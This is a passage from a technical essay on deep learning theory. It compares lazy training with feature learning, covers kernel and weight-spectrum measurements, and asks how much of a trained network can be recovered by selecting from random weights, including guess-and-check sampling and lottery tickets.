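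*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that, in this picture, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result, which "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the word "lazy" because a hidden layer as a whole keeps changing at any width, even though the change in each unit vanishes as the width grows. Both are right in a sense. If n activations each change by about 1/√n, the vector of changes has a length of about 1, however large n is. But the activation vector has a length of about √n, so the relative change still shrinks toward zero as n grows.

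A linear probe fitted by regression depends on the activations only through their pairwise dot products, divided by the width. In the infinite-width limit, training does not change these scaled dot products, so the probe works exactly as well on the untrained network as on the trained one.

### How the output scale decides

Small models can also train lazily. For example, the one-weight model f(w) = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 with output 0 and has to reach an output of 1. If α = 1, the weight must grow to about 1.41, and the slope of f grows by 41% on the way. If α = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, and the slope changes by about half a percent, so the model is nearly linear over the range that training covers.

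Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a general criterion. For squared error, training is lazy if

(distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. In the one-weight model this is 1/(2α). Multiplying a network's output by α multiplies slope and curvature alike, so the ratio falls as α grows, as long as the output starts at zero. Chizat and colleagues proved that practically any smooth model becomes lazy this way.

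They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with a standard image classifier, VGG-11, and raised α from 1 to ten million. Accuracy fell and then levelled off, as we would expect from a network turning into its own linearisation. Among widened networks, the linearised VGG-11 classified 61.7% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 89.7%. For a ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 56.7% and 91.0%. Older linear methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84%.

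I don't think missing features explain the whole gap, because the linearised VGG-11 classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, which suggests an optimisation problem too.

 Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearised network, designed specifically to avoid that problem, with a test accuracy of 77.4%.

In a network of width n, suppose the factor in front of the sum is 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate is raised to match. Each unit then contributes only 1/n to the output, so every unit's weights have to change substantially before the output changes by 1, and features change at any width. In the limit of infinite width, the state of the network is a distribution of units over possible weights, and training changes this distribution according to a differential equation.

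Researchers also use the name "mean-field theory" for a theory of training, which is easy to confuse with the mean-field theory of random networks. The training theory describes how the weights of a network, usually one with a single hidden layer, change from step to step. It allows feature learning, so a result about trained networks "in the mean-field limit" may not apply to untrained ones.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to deep networks. They considered scaling the initial weights, their multipliers and the learning rate, each by any power of the width n. If training neither diverges nor stalls, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

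| Scaling | Typical change in the last hidden layer's activations | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate proportional to 1/n | 1/√n | Fixed kernel |
| Tangent-kernel | 1/√n | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | Does not shrink with n | Feature learning |
| Maximal update, any depth | Does not shrink with n | Feature learning |

Yang and Hu proposed the last scaling, which lets every layer change as much as it can without diverging. They computed the limits for Word2Vec, a task in which a network learns a vector for each word. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the city vectors separated from the state vectors.

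They also proved that any feature-learning limit has an initial output of exactly zero. Within their family of scalings, a theorem about an infinitely wide network whose initial output is a Gaussian process with nonzero variance therefore applies to a network that won't learn features.

The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. It also applies only in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu point out that finite networks with the standard scaling do learn features, so knowing the scaling isn't enough to tell whether a particular network has learned them.

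### What fixed features cannot do

Several theorems show that the difference between the regimes can be very large. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with a linear target in d dimensions, y = w\*·x, where w\* has length 1. A model with r random linear features can only combine r random directions. If r is at most d/2, no combination is likely to come close to w\*, and the mean squared error is almost certainly at least 1/4, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A single trained unit avoids this limit because training can turn its weight vector towards w\*.

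For one ReLU neuron the cost is exponential. Their theorem takes Gaussian inputs and a target neuron with a weight vector of length d³ and a suitable bias. If r random features with coefficients uⱼ reach a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then with high probability

r · max |uⱼ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients has to be exponential in the dimension. The features can themselves be deep random networks. The proof builds a wave-like function out of about 6d² ReLU neurons that all share one direction. A wave in a randomly chosen direction has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance, so the features can't approximate the wave, and hence they must fail on at least one of the neurons in it.

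Gradient descent is known to learn single ReLU neurons on Gaussian inputs, at least without the bias. But the theorem requires a fit with an error of 1/50, and the target's pre-activation has a standard deviation of d³, which is a million in 100 dimensions. Random features might still give a rough approximation at that scale.

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compared random features, the tangent model and full training on the same problem. The target was a quadratic function of d Gaussian inputs, the activations were also quadratic, and data were unlimited. The paper's simulations with d = 450 agreed closely with its formulas. The table uses those formulas to give the share of the target's variance that each model fails to explain, for an example target that depends equally on 45 of 450 directions and on no others.

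| Hidden units | Random features | Tangent model | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 99% | 82% | 0% |
| 225 | 97% | 28% | 0% |
| 450 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Full training finds the 45 directions that matter. The tangent model fits the target only along the random directions its units started with, so it needs 450 units to cover every direction. With that many, it does as well as any other network on quadratic targets. Ghorbani and colleagues expect full training to keep its advantage on cubic and higher polynomials, which the tangent model can't fit at all when the number of units is only proportional to d.

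*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap when data are limited. When the number of examples was proportional to the dimension, networks with only a few units came close to the best possible accuracy, but random features and kernel methods did not.

All of these results assume a specific distribution of inputs, which leaves them open to the objection that the inputs were chosen to suit neural networks. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removed that objection with a class of targets that a two-layer ReLU network learns under every input distribution. Each target is true if at least one of m conditions holds, and each condition requires certain bits in its own block of m² bits to have certain values. Training takes one noisy step on the hidden layer and then fits the output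 layer. The running time grows like exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while a linear model on any fixed features needs a number of features exponential in m. The network gets some help because its hidden units are already sorted into the same blocks as the target.

### How fast the kernel changes in practice

These theorems show what feature learning can achieve, but not how much of it happens in an ordinary training run. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, using ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100. They trained the network normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and then trained only the linear model. Linearising before any training gives the classic tangent kernel, while linearising later gives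 a kernel already shaped by the data.

After three or four epochs of normal training, the learned kernel made at most a third as many errors as the initial one. After 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, it matched the fully trained network. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slow, steady rate, even when the learning rate was constant.

Over the same few epochs, the network settled into one region of low loss. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. Copies made very early ended up separated by a barrier of high loss, but copies made after two to three epochs did not.

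Networks trained with a very small learning rate still outperform their linearised copies during the first few epochs, so a large learning rate doesn't fully explain the gap. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern in a wider ResNet and a simple convolutional network, though all of these are small image classifiers by today's standards.

Some theory of transformers, the architecture of most language models, still assumes lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) uses this assumption to derive a bound on test error that falls as the amount of compute to the power −1/7. According to its appendix, the exponent need not be tight once the kernel starts to change during training. A full treatment would need, among other things, an equation for how the kernel changes and generalisation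 bounds for regression with a changing kernel.

The timing can also differ considerably from the ResNets'. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites an earlier interpretation of this as a late switch from lazy training to feature learning. If that's right, the kernel may look almost frozen halfway through training and still change completely afterwards.

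### Measuring the change in the kernel

Anyone with the initial and final weights of a network can run this check. Take a few hundred inputs, compute the gradient of the output for each one at initialisation, and fill a table K₀ with the dot products of all pairs. Repeat this with the final weights to get K₁. Fort and colleagues measure the distance between the tables as

S = 1 − Tr(K₀K₁) / √( Tr(K₀²) · Tr(K₁²) ),

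where Tr(K₀K₁) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. S is 0 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Suppose that K₀, computed on two inputs, has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off the diagonal, so that correcting the answer for one input strongly affects the answer for the other. After training, the off-diagonal entry is −0.2 and the diagonal is unchanged. Then S = 1 − 1.76/2.38, or about 0.26, which is a large change.

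No particular value of S separates lazy training from feature learning. Comparing K₀ across several random seeds helps determine whether the network is wide enough for the infinite-width formula for K, but not whether the kernel moved during training. The most direct test, which Fort and colleagues used, is to train the linearised network and see whether it performs as well as the real one. Unlike S, this test also shows whether the change in the kernel was useful.

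Gradients for a large model take a lot of memory and compute, since each has one entry per weight. A substitute that needs no gradients is the table of dot products between the last hidden layer's activations. Yang and Hu proved that in the wide limit this table changes if and only if the network learns features. For a fine-tuned language model, the starting point has to be the pretrained weights, so a small S only means that the fine-tuning was lazy.

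### Measuring the singular values of the weights

The second check needs only the final weights. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the most it can stretch any vector. For a large n × n matrix with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1/n, the singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, with density √(4 − s²)/π at s. The largest is very close to 2, usually within a few hundredths when n = 1,000.

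Now suppose that training adds a rank-one component, θuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This component measures how much of direction v the input contains, multiplies it by θ and adds the result along direction u. If u and v are unrelated to the random part, a singular value s above 2 must satisfy

θ · g(s) = 1,

where g(s) is the average of s/(s² − sₖ²) over the singular values sₖ of the random part. For a large matrix, g(s) = (s − √(s² − 4))/2. This equals 1 at s = 2 and falls towards zero as s increases, so the equation has a solution only if θ is greater than 1. The solution is

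s = θ + 1/θ.

Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi proved this in 2012 for rectangular matrices too. They also calculated how closely the matching singular vector aligns with the added direction. For a square matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between them is 1 − 1/θ².

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 (no outlier) | 0 |
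| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

If the entries have variance σ²/n instead, the edge and the threshold both scale by σ. For the standard ReLU recipe, the edge is at about 2.83, and a component needs a strength above 1.41 to produce an outlier.

A component of strength 0.8 has no visible effect on the singular values of a large matrix, but for an input along v it still shifts the layer's pre-activations by 0.8 standard deviations (root mean square over the units). So a layer may have learned something even when its spectrum looks random.

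Other measurements can find the same component easily. If we have the initial weights, we can subtract them from the final ones, which leaves only the component if training added nothing else. Without the initial weights, a good guess at v is enough. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix multiplies the length of a fixed vector by about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. With the extra component, the matrix multiplies the length of v by about √(1 + 0.8²), or 1.28, which is more than ten standard deviations above the random matrix's average.

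An outlier can have a trivial cause, such as a small nonzero mean. If the entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix have a mean of 0.003 instead of zero, the shift is less than a tenth of their standard deviation, but it adds a component of strength 3 and produces an outlier at 3.33. Shuffling the entries is a quick test for this, because an outlier caused by the mean remains after shuffling.

### The spike after one gradient step

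Gradient descent produces rank-one components almost at once. In a network with one hidden layer and an initial output near zero, the first step on squared error changes the weights of unit j by

Δwⱼ ≈ η uⱼ · average of [ y φ′(wⱼ·x) x ],

where uⱼ is the unit's output weight and the average runs over the training examples. We can split φ′ into its mean c and a remainder. The mean contributes ηc·uⱼ times the average of yx, which is the same vector for every unit. Stacked into a matrix, these changes have rank one.

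*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) analyses this step when the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion. The rank-one spike aligns the hidden weights with the linear part of the target. With a small learning rate, refitting the output layer afterwards gives better predictions than the original random features, but never better than the best linear function of the raw input. With a learning rate that grows with the width, the refitted network can beat that linear function for some targets. So an early outlier may reflect only a linear correlation between inputs and labels. It still breaks the assumption of independent weights, which is one reason estimators designed for random networks can fail after training.

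### The dispute over heavy tails

In many large trained networks, the singular values don't separate clearly into a random bulk and a few outliers. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney examined the weight matrices of published models. Smaller and older networks mostly had a bulk with some outliers. In large modern networks, the spectrum had a long tail, which they fitted with a power law and took as a sign of correlations at many scales. In later work, they used the fitted exponents to predict which published models were better, without any test data.

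Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow disagreed in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022). In the trained networks they studied, most singular values and their vectors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a random matrix, and only the largest ones deviated. They also found the tail did not in general follow a power law.

The scepticism about exponents seems reasonable, because the tail of a single matrix's spectrum may contain only a few dozen values, which makes a power law hard to establish. The two sides disagree less about whether trained weights depart from the random theory, since both find that the largest singular values do. But a heavy tail can also come from a few very large weights in random positions, because a matrix of independent heavy-tailed entries has a heavy-tailed spectrum. Here too, comparing the matrix with a shuffled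 copy of itself shows whether the tail comes from the sizes of the weights or from their arrangement.

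## How much of a trained network can be found by selecting from random weights

Researchers can reproduce part of the result of training while leaving most or all of a network's weights at their random values. They can generate random networks and keep one that fits the data, keep only some of the connections in a random network, or select a set of input vectors that makes a random network give the right answers.

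Whether a theorem about random networks still holds after such a selection depends on how strict the selection is. Suppose a random network lacks some property with probability δ, and we keep only the networks that pass a test, which a fraction p of random networks pass. Then at most a fraction δ/p of the networks we keep lack the property. If δ is one in a billion and one network in a thousand passes, at most one in a million of the kept networks lacks the property. If only one in 10¹² passes, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. We can measure the strictness of a selection as log₂(1/p) bits, so a test that one network in a thousand passes is about 10 bits.

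### Drawing whole networks until one fits

The simplest procedure, called guess and check, draws all the weights at random and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. This amounts to drawing one network from the posterior, with the initialisation as the prior.

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether SGD produces the same functions as sampling from the posterior. Their main experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, 10,000 MNIST digits labelled even or odd, and 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They trained a million networks until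 each fitted the training data, and drew a million functions from the posterior.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both procedures. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and weaker agreement for a recurrent network on film reviews. On the digits, the functions found with the tangent kernel, which describes lazy training, covered only about two thirds of the SGD runs. The team concluded that the preference for functions that generalise is mostly there before training, and that SGD only modifies it.

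The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the error rates of the 100 single images are enough to estimate the probability of any function. The two procedures will therefore agree on functions if they agree on which images are hard, and a badly written digit is probably hard for both. The posterior also came from the Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and not from drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images.

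In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled actual networks by guess and check, drawing random weights until a network fit the training data. To make this feasible, they used two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only 2 to 32 training images. Even so, a random function would fit 32 such labels only once in about four billion tries. Their network, a small convolutional design called LeNet, had over 10,000 weights and was large enough to fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess and check did about as well on new images as SGD networks with a similar training loss. This led them to the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would find one that generalises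 well.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only at similar loss, and acknowledged that SGD would do much better otherwise. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar results to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much larger range than usual. These weights make the network's outputs so large that the loss and its gradients almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD therefore stops at a solution that barely classifies them all correctly.

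With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD from these starting weights classified 83.6% of new images correctly, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the guess and check result didn't change, because rescaling the layers of the ReLU networks doesn't affect which class they predict. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved almost all of them. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not of guess and check. Adding layers tended to make the results of both methods worse, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

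Guess and check has to generalise to some extent, even without gradients. Averaged over possible training sets, at most a fraction (1 − ε)ᴺ of all random networks fit N training examples but get at least a fraction ε of new inputs wrong. If a fraction p of random networks fit the training set, then at most about (1 − ε)ᴺ/p of those have an error rate of ε or more. For N = 1,000 and p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, practically no fitting network has an error rate above 10%. If the 1,000 labels are coin flips, p is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is useless.

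Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, generalises when random networks produce the right labels fairly often, as they do for simple functions. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves, for example, that a typical random network that fits the training data generalises if a narrow network could have produced the labels.

### More data, wider networks, deeper networks

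The obvious objection to the experiments that used actual guessing is that their training sets were all tiny. Some earlier studies used methods from physics instead and found very different results from Peleg and Hein's. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), for example, typical networks that fit the training data had much higher test accuracy than normally trained ones, although the networks were very small.

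Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explains such disagreements. They used up to 600 training images in ten classes. A random function would fit all 600 once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries, which is too rare to find by guessing, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time in networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The more often the walk has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to accept a move back to it. They could work out how many networks have each combination from the correction needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally often. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

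The table gives test errors for the smallest of their three networks, which has about 76,000 weights.

| Training images | Digits, typical fitting network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fitting network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

The gap between the typical fitting network and gradient descent falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on the clothing, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the data grow. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both error rates fall. The typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7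 to 1.4. For the two larger networks, the ratio also rose on the digits and fell on the clothing, so it isn't clear that selection gets closer to gradient descent as the data grow.

The shape of the network can also determine whether selecting from random weights finds a solution that generalizes. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves this for matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. The network is a product of weight matrices, and a method called guess and check draws them at random until the product matches the known sums. In the paper's experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and rank one, and 15 sums were known.

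As the width grows, the entries of the random product become independent Gaussians. Matching the 15 known sums then gives no information about the rest, and guess and check does no better than ignoring the data. As the depth grows at a fixed width, a normalised product of random matrices comes close to rank one by itself, and almost every product that matches the known sums is also right about the rest. In the experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases.

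The proof for width covers linear and tanh networks but not ReLU networks, and the proof for depth covers only linear ones. The matrix sensing test is also unusually hard because the new sums have nothing in common with the known ones. A wide random network does better on digits because it gives similar images similar outputs.

Drawing random weights until they match a trained network is infeasible for language models, but the probability of a match can be estimated. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a chance of 1 in 10^(360 million) that the initialisation of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, produces a network with almost the same predictions as the trained one. This is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The true probability is probably higher,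 since their method tends to underestimate such probabilities. But training may also have moved some weights far outside the range that the initialisation normally produces, and such weights really would be improbable.

The volume hypothesis only compares networks that fit the training data, so a tiny probability doesn't refute it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the hypothesis doesn't predict how the absolute volume of solutions changes with dataset size. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version, in which training samples from the posterior, is likely false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training picks low-loss regions in proportion to their volume. As this version predicts, an image classifier they had deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images occupied a smaller volume than a normal one.

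### Guessing near trained weights

Random guessing works much better when it starts from a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little Gaussian noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often this raised the score on a task. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of perturbations that raised the score grew with model size. Good solutions were extremely rare near untrained weights.

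One training method tries thousands of random perturbations of a model's weights, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard methods such as reinforcement learning, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. The perturbations that helped most with one task usually hurt performance on others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found helpful perturbations for school-level maths problems in 12 of 18 models, and suggests that guessing succeeds when a wide region of weights around the model produces the desired behaviour.

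These experiments involve very little selection. Choosing the best of 5,000 random perturbations to a model with billions of weights supplies about 12 bits of information, and choosing the best 50 supplies about 400. That is too little to encode how to solve maths problems, so that knowledge must come from pretraining. The experiments are therefore about trained networks, even though the perturbations are random.

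### Lottery tickets

A finer kind of selection keeps some of a random network's connections and deletes the rest. A mask m records the choice, with a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that goes. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found masks by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw the initial weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, for example 20%, starting with those closest to zero.
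4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is as small as desired.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds. The surviving subnetwork is a lottery ticket if it trains from its original initial weights to about the accuracy of the full network.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a fully connected network for MNIST with 266,000 weights. A subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy did not fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights remained. On CIFAR-10, tickets in small convolutional networks learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

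As a control, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" kept the mask and drew new initial weights. The MNIST network with 21% of its weights left then took 2.5 times as long to learn as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. So the mask worked better with its original initial weights, at least in that network. In two of the convolutional networks, moderately pruned versions with new weights kept or even improved their accuracy, so the mask was useful on its own.

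A lottery ticket starts from random weights and must be trained before it works, and its mask comes from training a network to completion several times. Frankle and Carbin's experiments show that well-initialised subnetworks exist. They also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD works by finding and training one. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

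The original procedure failed in larger networks. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin, working with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, fixed it by resetting the surviving weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, instead of to θ₀. This method, which they called rewinding, produced tickets with 80% of the weights removed in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

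The same researchers gave a likely reason in 2020, when they applied the same barrier test as Fort and colleagues to pruned subnetworks. A subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy only when no barrier of high loss separated its trained copies. Subnetworks of small networks met this condition at initialisation, but those of larger networks needed some training first. The weights to which a large network is rewound are therefore no longer random, and a theorem about θ₀ doesn't cover them.

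### Masks in place of training

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, examined what a ticket needs from its initial weights. Drawing new values for the surviving weights or shuffling the old ones hurt training, but both worked much better if each weight kept its original sign. A ticket trained as well as the original even when all surviving weights in a layer were set to the same size, with their original signs, so the exact sizes of the initial weights hardly mattered.

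Zhou and colleagues also asked why pruned weights should be set to zero. Freezing those weights at their initial values instead gave worse networks in most cases. Pruning removes weights that end up near zero, and many of these had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. They concluded that masking is itself a kind of training.

If so, a mask should improve even an untrained network. A mask from ordinary magnitude pruning raised an untrained network's accuracy on MNIST from 10% to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights whose sign had not changed during training gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Giving all the weights the same magnitude raised these figures to 86% and 41%. All these masks still came from a training run, but the only information they transferred from it was which weights to keep and which to set to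 zero.

Vivek Ramanujan, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues optimised the mask directly in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). They gave every connection a score, used only the highest-scoring connections, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent while the weights stayed fixed. They found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. It used 30% of the Wide ResNet-50's roughly 69 million weights.

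This experiment trains a mask instead of the weights, and it still depends on gradient descent and a large labelled dataset. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can encode about 60 million bits, or nearly three bits for every weight of the ResNet-34 that the masked network matches in accuracy.

### Why a good mask exists

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2020) showed that for any ReLU network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth very probably contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function without training. The proof requires a width that grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The proof in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia et al., 2020) requires far less width.

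Both proofs approximate the target network one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies a number x by the weight w. The random network has an extra layer in between, and we keep a few of its units, each connected only to the input x. Unit i multiplies x by a random weight aᵢ, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by another random weight bᵢ. If x and aᵢ are positive, the unit contributes aᵢbᵢx. Together, the units with positive aᵢ therefore multiply a positive x by the sum of their products aᵢbᵢ, and the units with negative aᵢ do the same for a negative x. To approximate w, we choose the units so that the products in each group add up to almost w.

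Waiting for a single random number within ε of w takes on the order of 1/ε candidates. Sums are much more economical, because ten numbers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. Take these ten numbers between −1 and 1:

0.831, −0.412, 0.267, −0.954, 0.623, 0.145, −0.578, 0.358, −0.093, −0.731

If the target weight is 0.437, we can keep 0.267, −0.954, 0.623, 0.145 and 0.358, which add up to 0.439. An error of about 0.002 is typical when choosing from ten numbers. Each further number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the error, so with 20 numbers we can expect to get within a few millionths of the target.

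The random network therefore only has to be wider than the target by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε (and of the target's own size). It couldn't be much smaller, because specifying w to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and a mask over k candidates carries at most k bits.

The theorem holds for every target network of bounded size, including one that has memorised random labels. Therefore, the existence of a good subnetwork for some task is no evidence that the random network was prepared for that task. The proof also uses the target's weights to choose the mask, so someone has to train the target first.

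Selection must be able to delete single connections. Malach and colleagues showed that deleting only whole units amounts to regression on random features, which can need exponentially many features to approximate one ReLU neuron.

### Shuffling the mask

If the exact positions of the zeros matter, moving them should hurt the network's performance. Jingtong Su, Yihang Chen and colleagues tested this in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), as did Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2021). Both papers mainly examined methods that choose a mask before the real training starts, in the hope of avoiding the computation needed to train the full network.

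Frankle and his co-authors shuffled these masks within each layer, keeping the number of zeros the same, and separately tried the original masks with newly drawn weights. After training, both versions were at least as accurate as the originals. Both changes reduced accuracy when the masks came from magnitude pruning after training. Su and colleagues found that corrupting the data used to choose the early masks made hardly any difference. They then removed connections at random, with a simple rule for how many each layer should keep, and did about as well as the established methods or better.

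So the early pruning methods found how many weights each layer needs, but not which ones. For a 20-layer network, that is 20 numbers, although the masks can hold millions of bits. Any interpretation of the pattern of connections in such a mask first needs a comparison with a shuffled copy, because a result that is equally strong in the copy is not about individual connections.

### Training only the embeddings

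In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas froze all the internal layers of a transformer at their random initial values. They trained only the token and position embeddings at the input and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. The random layers can't adapt to the task, so the trained embeddings must encode the input in a form that these layers happen to handle.

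Sufficiently wide random transformers learned to do modular addition, add long decimal numbers, recall an item from earlier in the text, and check whether parentheses balance. They also learned to write simple text, but they had to be much wider than fully trained transformers to do it equally well, and they were worse at memorising facts. Zhong and Andreas found that the successful models' activations mostly stayed within a few directions, so the embeddings seem to steer the input into a small part of the random network that does something useful.

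Training both the input and output vectors is more powerful than regression on random features, which trains only the output end. With 200 symbols and a width of 1,024, these vectors contain about 410,000 trained numbers, while the complete table for addition modulo 200 has only 40,000 entries. The random layers supplied operations general enough for a suitable encoding to turn into addition, but they did not already implement addition.

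A transformer with random layers may well contain an algorithm if its embeddings were trained for those layers and have learned the task. It is therefore a poor null model for a method that looks for algorithms.

### The best choice and the typical draw

A theorem about random networks describes a typical draw, so it need not hold for a subnetwork selected by choosing the best of exponentially many masks. Suppose a unit has 1,000 incoming weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and every activation below it equals 1. If we delete a random half of the weights, the pre-activation is a sum of 500 independent Gaussians, with a standard deviation of about 22. If we instead delete the negative weights, about half still remain, but the pre-activation is about 399, which is 18 of those standard deviations from zero. The remaining weights all keep their initial values. Mean-field formulas assume that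 the mask doesn't depend on the weights, so they are correct for the random mask but not for the chosen one.

We can use the bound δ/p to see which guarantees survive selection. If random networks fit 16 images in two classes as often as random functions would, fitting them is a selection of about 16 bits. A guarantee that fails in one random network out of a billion then fails in at most one out of 15,000 networks found by guess and check, so these networks are still fairly ordinary random networks in most respects.

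A layer connecting n units to n units has n² weights, so it has 2^(n²) possible masks. For a guarantee to cover the best mask, its probability of failing for any single mask has to be well below 2^(−n²). Many theorems about wide layers have a failure probability of around e^(−cn) for some constant c, which is negligible for a typical random draw but far too large to cover every mask. At n = 1,000, selecting a mask means setting a million bits, while a theorem of this kind can cover a selection of only a thousand bits or so.

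A few statements hold for all masks at once and need no such margin. Deleting weights cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights, so any limit on the network's output derived from these sums also applies to every subnetwork. Deleting weights can, however, increase the largest singular value of a weight matrix. In a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of variance 1/1,000, this value is about 2, and deleting all the negative entries raises it to about 12.6.

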